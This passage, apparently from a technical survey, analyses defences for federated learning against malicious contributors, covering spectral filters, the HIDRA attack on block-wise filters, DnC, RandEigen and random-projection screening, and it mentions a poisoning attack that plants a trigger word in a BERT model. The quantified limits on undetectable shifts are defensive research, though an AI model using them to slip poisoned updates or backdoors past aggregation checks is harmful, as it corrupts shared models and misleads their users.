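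For Gaussian data with σ = 1, the largest variance that the server observes among honest points can be up to about (1 + √(d/n))². With 500 points in 500 dimensions that is 4, but the standard filter at 10% corruption stops only when the variance falls below about 1.7, so it keeps removing honest points. Anderson and Phillips found that its average error was 13.49, compared with 2.47 for the plain average. When they raised the threshold to allow for the small sample, the error fell to 1.07, about the same as for the average of the honest points alone. Their most extreme tests had 20 points in 500 dimensions, so d/n was 25. With a billion parameters and 100 contributors, d/n is ten million.

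The correction also requires the server to know the honest variance. A published robust method for estimating it from corrupted data often gave too low a value, and the filter failed catastrophically again.

A higher threshold lets attackers move the average further without being detected. If ten of 100 contributors send the same false update at distance R from the honest average, they move the plain average by R/10 and create a variance of 0.09R². To stay below a threshold V, they can move the average by at most √V/3. In the billion-parameter example, √V is about 3,163, so the limit is about 1,054. The filter still helps, because without it they could move the average three times as far while staying as close to the honest average as a typical honest update. But the hidden shift is thousands of times larger than σ√ε, which is about 0.3. The shift is smaller than the sampling noise of 3,162,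 but attackers can push in the same direction every round, while the noise changes direction.

### What a low effective rank changes

These calculations assume independent noise in all billion directions. If honest updates vary substantially in only a few directions, the effective rank replaces d. With an effective rank of 1,000 and σ still 1, the sampling error for 100 contributors is √(1,000 / 100), or about 3.2. The standard deviation in the top observed direction is about 4.2 instead of 3,163, so the same ten attackers can hide a shift of only about 1.4.

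This comparison is favourable because the total variance fell from a billion to 1,000 along with the rank. A server that has measured the typical length of its contributors' updates has an approximate value for the total variance. If the total variance is fixed at a billion, an effective rank of 1,000 means a standard deviation of 1,000 in each of the 1,000 directions. The table compares the three cases for 100 contributors, ten of them corrupted, with Gaussian noise spread evenly over the stated number of directions.

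| Directions of noise | Standard deviation in each | Sampling error | Shift that attackers can hide | Corruption floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000,000 | 1 | 3,162 | 1,054 | about 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 3.2 | 1.4 | about 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 3,162 | 1,387 | about 100 |

For updates of a given length, a low effective rank brings the achievable error closer to the floor mainly by raising the floor, so it does not reduce the damage. It does help a server whose updates are short because they have little noise outside a few directions.

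Whether large models have a low effective rank is uncertain. *Recoverable but Not Stationary* (2026) estimated the rank of gradient noise for several tasks on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a half-billion-parameter language model, and found values from single digits to the low teens. But each estimate used only a few dozen batches, so it could not have exceeded a few dozen. As a control, the researchers replaced every gradient with random noise of the same length and repeated the calculation. The gradients of a 3-billion-parameter model had a clearly lower rank than the noise. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the two results were practically the same, so the low rank there could have come entirely from the small sample.

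*Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) reports that 96 to 107 directions contain 95% of the gradient variance in three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. These figures come from 200 samples per model, and the paper warns against reading them as the true rank. The paper studies the privacy of a model's internal activations, so the figures are at best indirect evidence about parameter updates.

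Papers also differ in how they define effective rank. *Spectral Lens* (2026) divides each eigenvalue of the covariance matrix by their sum and takes the exponential of the entropy of the resulting shares. Suppose one direction has variance 1 and 1,000 others have variance 0.001 each. Total variance divided by largest variance gives an effective rank of 2. The entropy measure gives 63, and reaching 95% of the variance takes 901 directions. Only the first figure can go directly into the error bounds.

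*Spectral Lens* measures the gradients of one weight matrix at a time, mainly in the last attention layer, and notes that the result depends on the matrix chosen. A low rank in one matrix would not establish a low rank for the whole model. None of these measurements compares contributors who hold different data, which is the variation a server in federated learning faces.

### What efficient algorithms cannot reach

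Even with enough contributors, the most accurate estimator takes time exponential in d. The filter is fast but slightly less accurate. *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for Robust Estimation of High-Dimensional Gaussians* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart, 2016) gives strong evidence that any fast estimator must lose some accuracy.

Their result concerns statistical-query algorithms, which have access only to approximate averages over the whole population, such as the share of updates with a positive seventh entry or the variance along some direction, and not to individual data points. Most of the standard methods, including the filter, can be written this way. For Gaussian noise and an attacker who can both add and remove data, any such algorithm with an error substantially below σε√log(1/ε) needs more than polynomial time. The theoretically optimal error is of order σε.

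The proof hides the attack in one unknown direction. The data are exactly Gaussian in every direction perpendicular to it. Along the hidden direction they are not Gaussian, but their mean, variance and several higher moments match those of a Gaussian. An algorithm must then either estimate a huge number of even higher moments or search for the direction itself, and a high-dimensional space has exponentially many directions that are nearly perpendicular to one another. Checking random directions doesn't help, because the data almost always look Gaussian along them.

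The factor √log(1/ε) makes little difference in practice. It is about 2.1 when one contributor in a hundred is corrupted and 3.7 when one in a million is, whereas the √d in the error of the coordinate-wise median is about 32,000 for a model with a billion parameters. In Huber's milder model, a polynomial-time algorithm achieves an error of order σε, without the extra factor. If the server assumes only bounded variance, the filter's error of order σ√ε is the best possible up to a constant.

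Computing limits matter more if the server exploits sparsity. If the true mean has only s non-zero entries out of d, updates from about s × log d contributors are in principle enough for a robust estimate, and this number can be well below d. The known fast algorithms get only part of this benefit because they need about s² × log d contributors, and Diakonikolas and colleagues show that statistical-query algorithms cannot do much better. With s = 10,000, the requirement rises from a few hundred thousand contributors to more than a billion.

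### Adding a small clean dataset

A server with some trustworthy data of its own can use it where the contributors' updates are least reliable. *High Dimensional Distributed Gradient Descent with Arbitrary Number of Byzantine Attackers* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, AAAI 2026) presents such a method, which works even if most contributors are attackers.

A small clean dataset is not much use by itself. If the gradient of one example has standard deviation σ in every direction, the average over 50 clean examples is off by about σ√(d/50) for d parameters, which is 4,472σ for a billion. But this error is spread over all the directions, and the server needs the clean data in only a few of them. If only a fifth of the contributors are honest, the attackers can form four more groups that each look as plausible as the honest one. The differences between the five groups span at most four directions,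 so the server can use the clean data in just those directions to choose among the groups.

The method first filters the updates by looking at the top p directions of variance together, rather than only the largest. It removes updates at random until fewer than p directions have a suspiciously large variance, and updates that lie far out in these directions are more likely to be removed. Its estimate then uses the gradient of the clean data in the top p directions and the average of the remaining updates in all the others. The theory requires p to be more than 8 divided by the honest fraction, so more than 40 if a fifth are honest. With p = 41, the clean gradient contributes an error of about σ√(41/50), or 0.9σ, instead of 4,472σ.

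The proof holds even if the attacker knows the algorithm and every honest gradient, but it requires the clean dataset to stay secret. An attacker who knew the random error in the clean gradient could inflate the variance along the direction of that error, and the server would then adopt the whole error.

Let h be the honest fraction, b the number of examples that each contributor uses and c the number of clean examples. If the attacker cannot choose which contributors to corrupt, the error is of order

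(σ / √h) × (1/√c + 1/√b).

An attacker who can choose them raises the last term to 1/√(hb). Both results match lower bounds that Liu, Huang and colleagues prove. Zeno, an earlier defence that also uses clean data, has an additional factor of √d.

These error bounds hold only if the number of contributors grows in proportion to the number of parameters, d, so having too few contributors is still a problem for this method. With a billion parameters and 100 contributors, 80% of them honest, the paper's full bound allows an error of about 87,000 times the standard deviation of one contributor's update along a single direction. A typical honest update is only about 32,000 of these standard deviations from the mean, so the bound is too loose to be useful.

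The experiments are also small. On simulated regression problems with 500 contributors, 80% of them corrupted, the method did about as well as Zeno when the model had 20 parameters and clearly better when it had 100. It also did better overall on handwritten digits, using a network with about 25,000 parameters, 50 times the number of contributors, so the method can work outside the range the theory covers. But the attackers sent only random noise or reversed gradients, and all the contributors had data from the same distribution. In the regression tests, Liu and colleagues also set p to 5 or 2, although their theorem requires more than 40 or 10.

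## Cheaper versions of the strong estimators

With enough contributors, a spectral filter's error does not grow with the number of parameters, d. But the filter as written needs the covariance matrix, which has d² entries. For a small image classifier with 320,000 parameters, that is about 10¹¹ entries, or 410 gigabytes at four bytes each. For a model with a billion parameters, the matrix takes up four million terabytes.

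Finding the direction of largest variance in such a matrix is also slow. *Attacking Byzantine Robust Aggregation in High Dimensions* (Choudhary, Kolluri and Saxena, 2023) estimates that it takes 150 seconds on one processor core when d is 10,000, and the time grows with the cube of d. For 320,000 parameters it would take about 57 days, and the filter repeats the calculation each time it removes updates.

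### Filtering block by block

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates*, avoided these problems by cutting each update into blocks of 1,000 parameters and running the filter on each block separately, so each covariance matrix has only a million entries. The server then joins the block averages into one full-length vector. They did the same with No-Regret, a related method that lowers the weight of suspicious updates instead of removing them.

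In the tests, 20 of 100 contributors were malicious, and the models learned to classify handwritten digits (MNIST) or small pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST). The two block-wise methods did well under every attack, while each of the older rules failed under at least one attack.

However, the proofs that the corruption error has no factor of √d apply to whole updates. Zhu and colleagues mention that splitting the parameters into K groups multiplies the number of samples needed by √K, but leave out the details.

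Filtering in blocks adds error because each filter has to tolerate some extra variance, or it would remove too many honest updates. Implementations set the threshold at roughly 4.5 to 9 times the honest variance. If the threshold is V, attackers who make up a share ε of the contributors can shift the average of one block by about √(εV) without crossing it. They can do this in every block at once. The squares of the errors add up, so with c blocks the total error is about √(εVc). A model with 320,000 parameters has 320 blocks, so the total error is 18 times the error in one block. With a billion parameters, the total is 1,000 times the error in one block.

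A filter for the whole update could detect this attack because the attackers push in all the blocks together. If their updates are a distance R from the honest average in each of 320 blocks, they are R√320 away along the direction that combines these pushes. The variance they add in that direction is therefore 320 times as large as in a single block, while independent honest noise is no larger there than in any other direction. Block-wise filtering can't detect this increase because it computes only the 1 in 320 entries of the covariance matrix that relate parameters within the same block.

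### The HIDRA attack

Choudhary and colleagues turned this weakness into an attack called HIDRA. The attackers all send the same vector, shifted from the honest average as far as each block's threshold allows, so the filter removes none of them. They shift it in the direction opposite to the honest average, which shrinks the server's step, so the model learns little in each round.

Choudhary and colleagues prove that an attack can force a block-wise filter's error to at least order √(εd) times the standard deviation of the honest updates in their most variable direction. Up to logarithmic factors, no attack can cause a larger error. A block-wise filter's error can therefore grow with d at the same rate as that of the coordinate-wise median, which the spectral filter was meant to improve on.

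The worst case occurs only if honest updates vary by a similar amount in every block. If many blocks hardly varied, a server could limit attackers more by setting lower thresholds for those blocks. The attacked implementation used a single threshold for all blocks, based on the most variable one. Separate thresholds would not remove the problem, because each would still have to exceed the honest variance in its block.

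In the experiments, 20 of 100 contributors were corrupted and the server ran the block-wise filter. The table gives the loss of accuracy in percentage points.

| Dataset | Parameters | Attackers see all updates | Attackers see only their own |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 320,000 | 87 | 86 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 320,000 | 70 | 65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,700,000 | 62 | 26 |

On MNIST, accuracy fell from 94% to 7%, which is worse than guessing among ten digits. Earlier attacks lowered accuracy by less than five points in the same setting. No-Regret lost as much accuracy as the filter on the first two datasets and was too slow to run on the third. Accuracy also fell with fewer attackers, by 74 points on Fashion-MNIST with 5% of contributors corrupted and by just over 20 points on CIFAR-10 with 10%. The measured error closely followed the predicted growth with √d.

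These tests used one type of small network, with data distributed at random among the contributors. Choudhary and colleagues acknowledge that HIDRA is also easy to recognise if a defender looks for it.

### Scoring a sample of coordinates

Another shortcut is to examine only a small part of each update. *Manipulating the Byzantine* (Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, 2021) introduced a defence that does this, Divide-and-Conquer (DnC), which is the one STRIKE defeated on handwritten characters. The server screens the updates using some randomly chosen coordinates as the fingerprint. It finds the direction of largest variance among those coordinates and removes a fixed fraction of the updates, those furthest out along that direction. It then averages the remaining updates at full length.

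Shejwalkar and Houmansadr tested DnC against several attacks, including one they designed to target it. On CIFAR-10, DnC's worst loss of accuracy was about 6 points, while the best earlier defence lost 37 points on one network and 33 on another. On Purchase, a dataset of shopping records, the worst loss was 1.8 points with DnC and 11.6 with the best earlier defence.

A random sample of coordinates can reveal a change spread over many parameters, but it often misses one concentrated in a few. If the server samples 10,000 coordinates out of a billion, each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being included. The sample will therefore almost certainly miss a huge change to a single parameter, which is the attack that defeats Krum.

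Choudhary and colleagues found another gap in DnC that would remain even if the server examined every coordinate. DnC computes the direction of largest variance only once in each sample. One attacker can send an extreme update that determines this direction, while the others push at right angles to it and look ordinary along it. DnC then removes the extreme update and keeps the rest. A spectral filter would recalculate the direction after the removal and find the remaining attackers. In a test on 1,000 coordinates of CIFAR-10 gradients, the error grew with no apparent limit as the attackers moved further out.

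### Finding the direction without the matrix

Choudhary and colleagues argue that the computing problem is fundamental. They show that, for one class of inputs, comparing the output of a fast and accurate robust aggregator with the plain average would quickly reveal the direction of largest variance. The fastest methods they know of for finding that direction take time proportional to the smaller of d³ and n²d, where n is the number of contributors.

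That is a serious obstacle only when n is large. The direction of largest variance is a weighted combination of the updates' deviations from their average, so the server can calculate it from a table of the inner products between every pair of updates. With 100 contributors, this table has 10,000 entries, however large the model is. Filling it takes about n²d operations, the same as Krum. For the CIFAR-10 network that is 1.7 × 10¹⁰ operations, which a graphics card can do in well under a second. The server can reuse the table after each removal. With 100 contributors, it can therefore run the exact filter on whole updates, without blocks or samples.

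The protection this adds also depends on n. With 320,000 parameters, independent noise of standard deviation σ in each, and a tenth of the contributors corrupted, attackers can hide a shift of about 0.3σ from the whole-update filter and about 6σ from the block-wise one. These figures assume that contributors vastly outnumber parameters and that each filter allows no more variance than honest updates have.

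With only 100 contributors, chance alone raises the largest variance that the server observes among honest updates to about 17σ² in a block and 3,300σ² in the whole update. The filters' thresholds have to rise accordingly, so attackers can hide a shift of about 19σ from the whole-update filter and 25σ from the block-wise one. The whole-update filter loses most of its advantage because it is also weak with so few contributors. If each block has one strong direction of variation of its own, the gap stays wider, and attackers could hide about 0.9σ from the whole-update filter and 6σ from the block-wise one.

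### RandEigen

All four people behind *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* worked at the same university as the HIDRA team, and two of them, Kolluri and Saxena, helped to design the attack. In that paper, Lee, Kolluri and colleagues (2025) propose RandEigen, a filter that works on a random projection of the whole update:

1. Multiply every update by the same random matrix to get a fingerprint of length k, where k is 100 times the logarithm of d. For a billion parameters, k is about 2,000.
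2. Estimate the direction of largest variance among the fingerprints. The server starts from a random vector and repeatedly multiplies it by the fingerprints' covariance matrix, which turns it towards that direction.
3. Stop if the variance along this direction has changed by no more than 0.001% since the previous pass.
4. Otherwise, remove updates at random, with a probability proportional to how far their fingerprints lie from the mean along that direction. The most extreme one always goes.
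5. Repeat from step 2. Stop in any case after 2εn passes, or once no more than (1 − 5ε)n updates remain.
6. Average the remaining updates at full length.

Every number in the fingerprint combines all d parameters, and this kind of projection nearly preserves the distances between updates. A push spread thinly over 320 blocks therefore still appears as one large displacement. Blocks and coordinate samples discard the relations between most pairs of parameters, whereas the projection approximately preserves the variance in every direction the updates span.

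The stopping rule in step 3 replaces the fixed threshold, so the server doesn't have to know the honest variance in advance, and attackers have no known limit to stay under. The server still needs an estimate of ε. The attacker may know the algorithm and all the honest updates, but not the server's random choices.

### What RandEigen costs

Lee and colleagues describe RandEigen as the first robust aggregator whose running time is nearly proportional to nd and whose error bound does not contain d. Theorists had published two methods with similar properties in 2019, but Choudhary and colleagues considered them impractical. One requires optimisation software that they could not find for large d, and the other requires knowing in how many directions the attackers push.

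In the image experiments, RandEigen took about 2.5 seconds per round and the block-wise filter about 37. Larger blocks would reduce the accumulated error but slow the filter sharply. Increasing the block size from 1,000 to 5,000 parameters raised the time per round from 35 seconds to 263.

The projection compares less favourably with the exact filter. Multiplying the updates by a dense random matrix takes n × d × k operations. For 100 contributors and a billion parameters, that is about 2 × 10¹⁴ operations, while the table of inner products takes 10¹³. The projection saves work only if there are more than about 2,000 contributors.

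### What the guarantee allows

The proof assumes that fewer than one contributor in twelve is corrupted. The error, averaged over the algorithm's random choices, is then at most

√20 × (2/ε + 2) × s,

where s is the standard deviation of the honest updates in their most variable direction.

The formula does not contain d, but the error it allows is very large and grows as corruption becomes rarer. The limit is 116s when one contributor in 12 is corrupted and 903s when one in 100 is. For one in 100, the original filter's limit is about 0.1s, ignoring constant factors. With Gaussian noise and ε = 0.01, an attacker can shift the coordinate-wise median by 0.0127σ√d, which is less than 903σ for any model with fewer than five billion parameters. RandEigen may do much better than its bound in practice, but the proof does not show that its error is close to the best possible.

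The number of contributors also matters, because s describes the honest updates that the server received. With a billion parameters, independent noise and about 100 contributors, s is around 3,160σ. The bound then allows an error about 90 times as large as the distance between a typical honest update and the mean.

The guarantee for the projection is also weak. Lee and colleagues prove that the projection changes an update's chance of removal by less than about 0.11, except with a probability of at most 8/d^0.225, where d is the number of parameters. For their image networks, with about 260,000 parameters, this bound is 48% for each update. For a billion parameters it is still 7.5%, so with 100 contributors the proof does not rule out several failures in one round.

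### Tests against HIDRA and other attacks

The experiments are more encouraging than the bound. Lee and colleagues ran HIDRA with a fifth of the contributors corrupted, well above the proof's limit. Besides the two image datasets, they used SST-2, where the language model BERT classifies sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. The table gives percentage accuracy.

| Dataset | Plain average, no attack | Plain average, HIDRA | Block-wise filter, HIDRA | RandEigen, HIDRA |
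|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 94.5 | 10.0 | 9.8 | 93.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 81.1 | 8.8 | 10.1 | 76.8 |
| SST-2 | 94.5 | 44.8 | 43.7 | 92.7 |

Under this attack the block-wise filter was no better than no defence, but RandEigen recovered most of the lost accuracy. It also did about as well as the block-wise methods against older attacks. One of these plants a trigger word that makes the language model give the attacker's chosen answer. The trigger worked every time with a plain average and 6.6% of the time with RandEigen. Without any attack, RandEigen lowered accuracy by at most two points. It protected the model until about a third of the contributors were corrupted.

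Lee and colleagues attribute RandEigen's success against HIDRA to the absence of both blocks and a fixed threshold, but the experiments do not separate their effects. HIDRA places its updates just below a threshold that RandEigen doesn't use, so it is an adaptive attack on the older filters only. None of the attacks in the paper was designed for RandEigen's own stopping rule. Lee and colleagues also note that an attack might succeed without shifting the average much in any round, in which case a bound on the shift would not prevent it.

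An independent group, Huang, Shao and Baluta (2025), has since used RandEigen on larger language models, with up to 410 million parameters. In *Watermark Robustness and Radioactivity May Be at Odds in Federated Learning*, they studied contributors who put a hidden statistical mark in their training text so that they could later prove the model had learned from it. The server used RandEigen to remove these contributors' updates. Two, five or nine of the 30 contributors used the mark.

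RandEigen removed more than 90% of the marked updates, and the mark was no longer detectable in the trained model. But about half of the updates it removed were unmarked. With nine marked contributors, that means it excluded roughly eight of the 21 unmarked ones. The model's error rose by at most 0.34%, so excluding them did little harm here, where their data probably resembled everyone else's.

In another test, Huang and colleagues gave all the contributors machine-written text and made the mark so weak that the marked and unmarked groups were almost indistinguishable. About 60% of the marked updates survived, and 93% of the removed updates were unmarked. If two of the 30 contributors were marked, removing updates at random would produce the same 93%. RandEigen's stopping rules would let it discard about a third of the contributors in this case, even though it had found no real outliers.

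## What a random projection preserves

RandEigen looks for attackers in a random projection of the updates, which shrinks each update from a billion numbers to a few thousand. How well this works depends on how much of the updates' geometry the projection preserves. It preserves distances very well, but may not preserve the variance in the most variable direction, which spectral filters rely on.

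### Distances between fixed updates

In one common kind of random projection, each of the k fingerprint numbers is a sum of all d entries of the update, each with a random plus or minus sign, divided by √k. For the update (3, 4), each sum is ±3 ± 4, which gives 7, 1, −1 or −7 with equal probability. Its square is 49 or 1, so the average square is 25, the same as the squared length of the update, 3² + 4². The squared length of the fingerprint is the average of k such squares, so it gets closer to 25 as k grows. With k = 1,000, the typical error in the squared length is 4.5% or less, however many entries the update has.

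A projection is linear, so subtracting one fingerprint from another gives the fingerprint of the difference between the two updates. Distances therefore survive as well as lengths do. William Johnson and Joram Lindenstrauss proved the first result of this kind in 1984, and it bears their names. Shestakov, Aletov and Beznosikov (2026), in *On Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transforms for Byzantine-Robust Optimization*, state the property for any two fixed vectors u and v. With probability at least 1 − δ, a random k-by-d matrix R satisfies

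(1 − β) × |u − v|² ≤ |Ru − Rv|² ≤ (1 + β) × |u − v|²

where the bars stand for length. The number β is the distortion, the largest relative error in a squared distance, and δ is the probability of failure. The required k grows with log(1/δ)/β² and does not depend on d. For example, 50 updates form 1,225 pairs. By a standard tail bound, about 5,300 fingerprint numbers are enough to preserve all 1,225 squared distances to within 10%, with a probability of 99%.

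A random sample of coordinates usually misses a change to a single parameter, while a projection spreads the change over all k numbers and keeps its length. Shestakov and colleagues compared the two methods on gradients of ResNet-18, an image classifier, compressing each gradient to half its size. The error in the inner product of two gradients, as a share of the product of their lengths, averaged 0.2 for a sample of coordinates and less than 0.01 for a Gaussian projection. On random matrices, both errors were below 0.001, so tests on synthetic noise would not have revealed the difference.

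Inner products need more care than distances because the guarantee limits their error only to β times the product of the two vectors' lengths. Suppose two honest updates have a billion parameters, share a mean of length 1,000, and have independent noise of standard deviation 1 in each parameter. Each update is about 31,600 long, and their inner product is about a million. With k = 10,000, the projection typically changes this inner product by about ten million. The fingerprints therefore preserve the lengths to within a percent or two, but almost no information about whether the two updates agree.

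The property also holds only for vectors chosen independently of the matrix. An attacker who sees the matrix first can choose an update for which the property fails.

### All combinations of the updates

A robust average is a weighted combination of the updates, and the weights depend on the fingerprints. The server can't list in advance the few combinations that matter, so it needs a projection that preserves the length of every weighted combination of the updates.

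This takes a longer fingerprint. With 50 updates and only 49 fingerprint numbers, there is always some set of weights, not all zero, for which the weighted fingerprints add up to zero. Unless the updates are themselves redundant, the same combination of full updates is not zero, so the projection has lost it completely. The fingerprint must therefore be at least as long as the number of contributors, n. The subspace embedding theorem that Zuo and colleagues use gives a sufficient length. With probability at least 1 − δ, the projection preserves the squared length of every combination to within β if

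k ≥ (18 / β²) × (n + 2 ln(2/δ)).

For 50 contributors and δ = 0.01, the second bracket is 60.6. Limiting the distortion to 0.5 then takes about 4,400 numbers, and limiting it to 0.1 takes about 109,000, 20 times as many as are needed to preserve the pairwise distances.

Zuo and colleagues' screening method, Projected Dimensionality Reduction (PDR), relies on this theorem when it applies weights computed from fingerprints to the full updates. The server can draw a new matrix in every round.

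The proof compares the server's result with the honest average. Both are combinations of the updates, so their difference is one too, and its squared length is at most 1/(1 − β) times what the fingerprints show. Among the fingerprints, the robust rule keeps its usual guarantee, which limits the squared error to a multiple of the largest expected squared distance between two honest fingerprints. Those squared distances are at most 1 + β times the original ones. Together, the steps multiply the permitted squared error by

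(1 + β) / (1 − β).

A distortion of 0.5 triples the permitted squared error, and a distortion of 0.1 raises it by 22%. Measured as a distance, the error grows by 73% and 11% respectively. The error that remains after long training, which Zuo and colleagues call a floor, is an upper limit for the rules they study, and other rules may do better.

PDR works with rules that give each contributor a single weight based on distances, such as Krum and the geometric median. It does not work with the coordinate-wise median or the trimmed mean, because each number in a fingerprint mixes all the parameters.

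### Projected Dimensionality Reduction in practice

Zuo and colleagues tested PDR on three sets of small photographs, with 50 contributors, 100 rounds and fingerprints of 4,096 numbers. They divided the data unevenly among the contributors and made 10% or 30% of them malicious. For a single round at δ = 0.01, the theorem gives a distortion of about 0.52 for fingerprints of this length, so the permitted squared error slightly more than triples.

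The table shows one of their settings, in which 30% of the clients were attackers and the dataset was TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes of photographs. The attackers sent the mean of the honest updates plus 0.7 standard deviations in every parameter. MCA is a rule that gives distant updates less weight. The times cover only the server's aggregation step.

| Rule | Accuracy, full updates (%) | Accuracy, PDR (%) | Seconds, full updates | Seconds, PDR |
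|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 31.6 | 29.6 | 8.69 | 0.17 |
| Bulyan | 49.7 | 42.7 | 9.13 | 0.22 |
| Geometric median | 54.2 | 54.1 | 2.90 | 0.24 |
| MCA | 54.2 | 54.3 | 1.15 | 0.22 |

The geometric median and MCA usually kept their accuracy to within about a point on this dataset and on CIFAR-100. Bulyan often lost accuracy, by as much as eight points, when 30% of the contributors were malicious. Its second step works on each parameter separately, which a single weight per contributor can't reproduce. Bulyan's guarantee also didn't apply, since it requires at least 63 contributors when 15 are malicious. On CIFAR-10, PDR sometimes raised accuracy by ten points and sometimes lowered it by ten, so chance probably explains many of the smaller differences there.

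In several settings, the original rule failed to train the model at all, and so did PDR. For instance, when 30% of contributors sent reversed gradients, neither version of the geometric median worked on TinyImageNet. This fits the theory, in which a projection preserves whatever robustness the original rule has.

Zuo and colleagues also tried shorter fingerprints on CIFAR-10, with random noise from 10% of the contributors. Accuracy barely changed with fingerprints of 1,024 numbers, which are too short for the theorem's guarantee to hold with 50 contributors. Fingerprints can therefore probably be shorter than the theorem requires, although random noise is an easy attack to withstand. None of the four attacks in the experiments exploited the projection.

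PDR made Krum and Bulyan about 35 to 120 times as fast, but it sometimes cut MCA's time by less than a third. The projection doesn't save arithmetic, though. Seven eighths of the entries in the projection matrix are zero, so each parameter contributes to about 512 of the 4,096 fingerprint numbers. Projecting n updates therefore takes about 512nd operations, while comparing the full updates with one another takes about n²d, which is 50nd for 50 updates. The paper's count of nd operations leaves out the factor of 512.

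PDR's measured speed must come from the hardware. Zuo and colleagues note that the projection is one large matrix multiplication, which graphics cards do in parallel. A server can compare full updates in the same way, by computing the table of their inner products, which would take less work than PDR. Other projections do save arithmetic. Shestakov and colleagues list Count Sketch, which takes about d operations per update, and structured transforms, which take about d log d, although the guarantees for these depend on how the server builds them.

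### Why the permitted error still grows with d

Because the projection preserves distances, the error of the robust rule in PDR still grows with √d, even though the rule receives only 4,096 numbers per contributor.

If the honest updates have independent noise of standard deviation σ in each of their d parameters, two of them are typically σ√(2d) apart. Their fingerprints are about the same distance apart but have only k entries, so the noise in each entry must be about σ√(d/k). If a rule's error is proportional to the noise per entry times the square root of the number of entries, its error on the fingerprints is proportional to σ√(d/k) × √k = σ√d, the same as on the full updates.

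The number of parameters does not appear in the final bound of Zuo and colleagues, which limits the squared error to

2cε × (1 + β)/(1 − β) × (S + 2H).

ε is the corrupted fraction, and c is a constant that depends on the robust rule. S is an upper bound on the total variance of the noise in one contributor's gradient, and H is an upper bound on the squared distance between that contributor's noise-free gradient and the overall gradient. If the noise has the same variance σ² in each of the d parameters, S is dσ², so the full bound still depends on d.

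With a billion parameters, a tenth of the contributors corrupted, c = 1 and no heterogeneity, the original rule may be off by up to 14,000σ. At a distortion of 0.5, PDR raises this limit to about 24,500σ. With enough contributors, a filter that can rely on the largest variance has an error of about 0.3σ, ignoring constants. PDR therefore raises the limit only modestly compared with the rule it speeds up, but that limit was already very high.

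### The largest variance in a fingerprint

A spectral filter avoids the factor of √d because it compares a shift with the variance along a single direction. If a server runs the filter on fingerprints, the projection must preserve that comparison. None of the defence papers works out how projection affects the comparison when the noise in the updates differs between directions, but the effect follows from standard bounds on random matrices.

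A projection roughly preserves squared lengths, so it also roughly preserves the total variance. But the fingerprints can vary in only k directions. With a billion parameters and σ = 1, the total variance is a billion. If k is 10,000, each fingerprint direction has a variance of 100,000, or a standard deviation of about 316, compared with 1 in every direction of the full updates.

For unequal noise, the standard deviation of honest fingerprints in their most variable direction is at most about

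√(largest variance) + √(total variance / k).

Shestakov and colleagues state a bound on the size of a random matrix. When the noise is equal in all directions, their bound gives this result up to a constant.

The attackers' shift does not grow in the same way, because it is one vector and the projection keeps its length to within a few percent. A displacement of 100 is 100 standard deviations in the full updates, which is easy to detect, but only about a third of a standard deviation in the fingerprints.

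A small sample inflates the observed variance too, as it does for full updates. The two effects add up, so the observed standard deviation in the most variable direction is about

√(largest variance) + √(total variance / k) + √(total variance / n).

Without a projection, the middle term disappears. With 100 contributors, the last term is 3,162, and the projection adds only 316. With a million contributors, the last term is about 32, and the projection raises the total from about 33 to about 350.

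The table gives these figures for fingerprints of 10,000 numbers and a total variance of a billion. The last two columns give the most that a tenth of the contributors could shift the average undetected by all sending the same false update, assuming the filter tolerates exactly the variance of honest updates.

| Contributors | Directions of noise | Standard deviation, full updates | Standard deviation, fingerprints | Hidden shift, full updates | Hidden shift, fingerprints |
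|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000,000,000 | 3,163 | 3,479 | 1,054 | 1,160 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000,000 | 33 | 349 | 11 | 116 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1,032 | 1,348 | 344 | 449 |

In the first row, the filter is weak with or without the projection because it has so few contributors. In the second row, a million contributors make the filter on full updates about a hundred times as sensitive, but the projection removes most of that improvement. In the third row, the effective rank is only 1,000, and the projection makes the filter about 31% worse.

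A projection therefore weakens a spectral filter only slightly if the fingerprint is much longer than the number of contributors, n, or the effective rank. A fingerprint ten times as long as n increases the shift attackers can hide by at most 32%, and one a hundred times as long increases it by at most 10%. If the fingerprint length, k, is smaller than both n and the effective rank, attackers can hide a much larger shift in the fingerprints than in the full updates. With unlimited contributors and equal noise, the hidden shift grows from about 0.3σ to about 0.3σ × √(d/k), so the error again grows with √d.

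### When a projection saves work

Projecting the updates with a dense random matrix takes less work than running the exact filter only if the fingerprint length k is smaller than the number of contributors n, which is also when the projection can hide large shifts. A server that uses a dense matrix can therefore save work and keep the filter's sensitivity only if the effective rank is well below n. Count Sketch and the structured transforms avoid much of this conflict because the work they require hardly depends on k. A system that uses fingerprints to reduce transmission also avoids much of it, because the extra arithmetic may be acceptable there.

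RandEigen's fingerprints of about 2,000 numbers are long enough for small groups of contributors. With equal noise, the projection adds about 22% to the standard deviation in the most variable direction for 100 contributors, and about 12% for 30, the number in the watermarking tests.

With a very large number of contributors, the projection would raise the standard deviation from 1 to about 700. Attackers who make up 1% of the contributors could then hide a shift of about 70σ, compared with 0.1σ in the full updates. This shift is within RandEigen's error limit, which is 903σ at that level of corruption. But Lee and colleagues prove the limit for a version of the filter that uses full updates, then argue that the projection changes little. The hidden shift grows with √(d/k), and their k grows only with the logarithm of d. For models with more than about 200 billion parameters and enough contributors,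 the shift would exceed 903σ. The claim that the error doesn't depend on d is therefore unlikely to hold for the projected filter in general.

### Spectral Sentinel

*Spectral Sentinel* (Mishra, 2025) proposes a filter that examines all the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, which are the variances along its main directions. The Marchenko-Pastur law describes how these eigenvalues spread out when the data are pure noise. Mishra argues that honest updates follow this law even when contributors hold different data, and that attacks produce eigenvalues outside the expected range.

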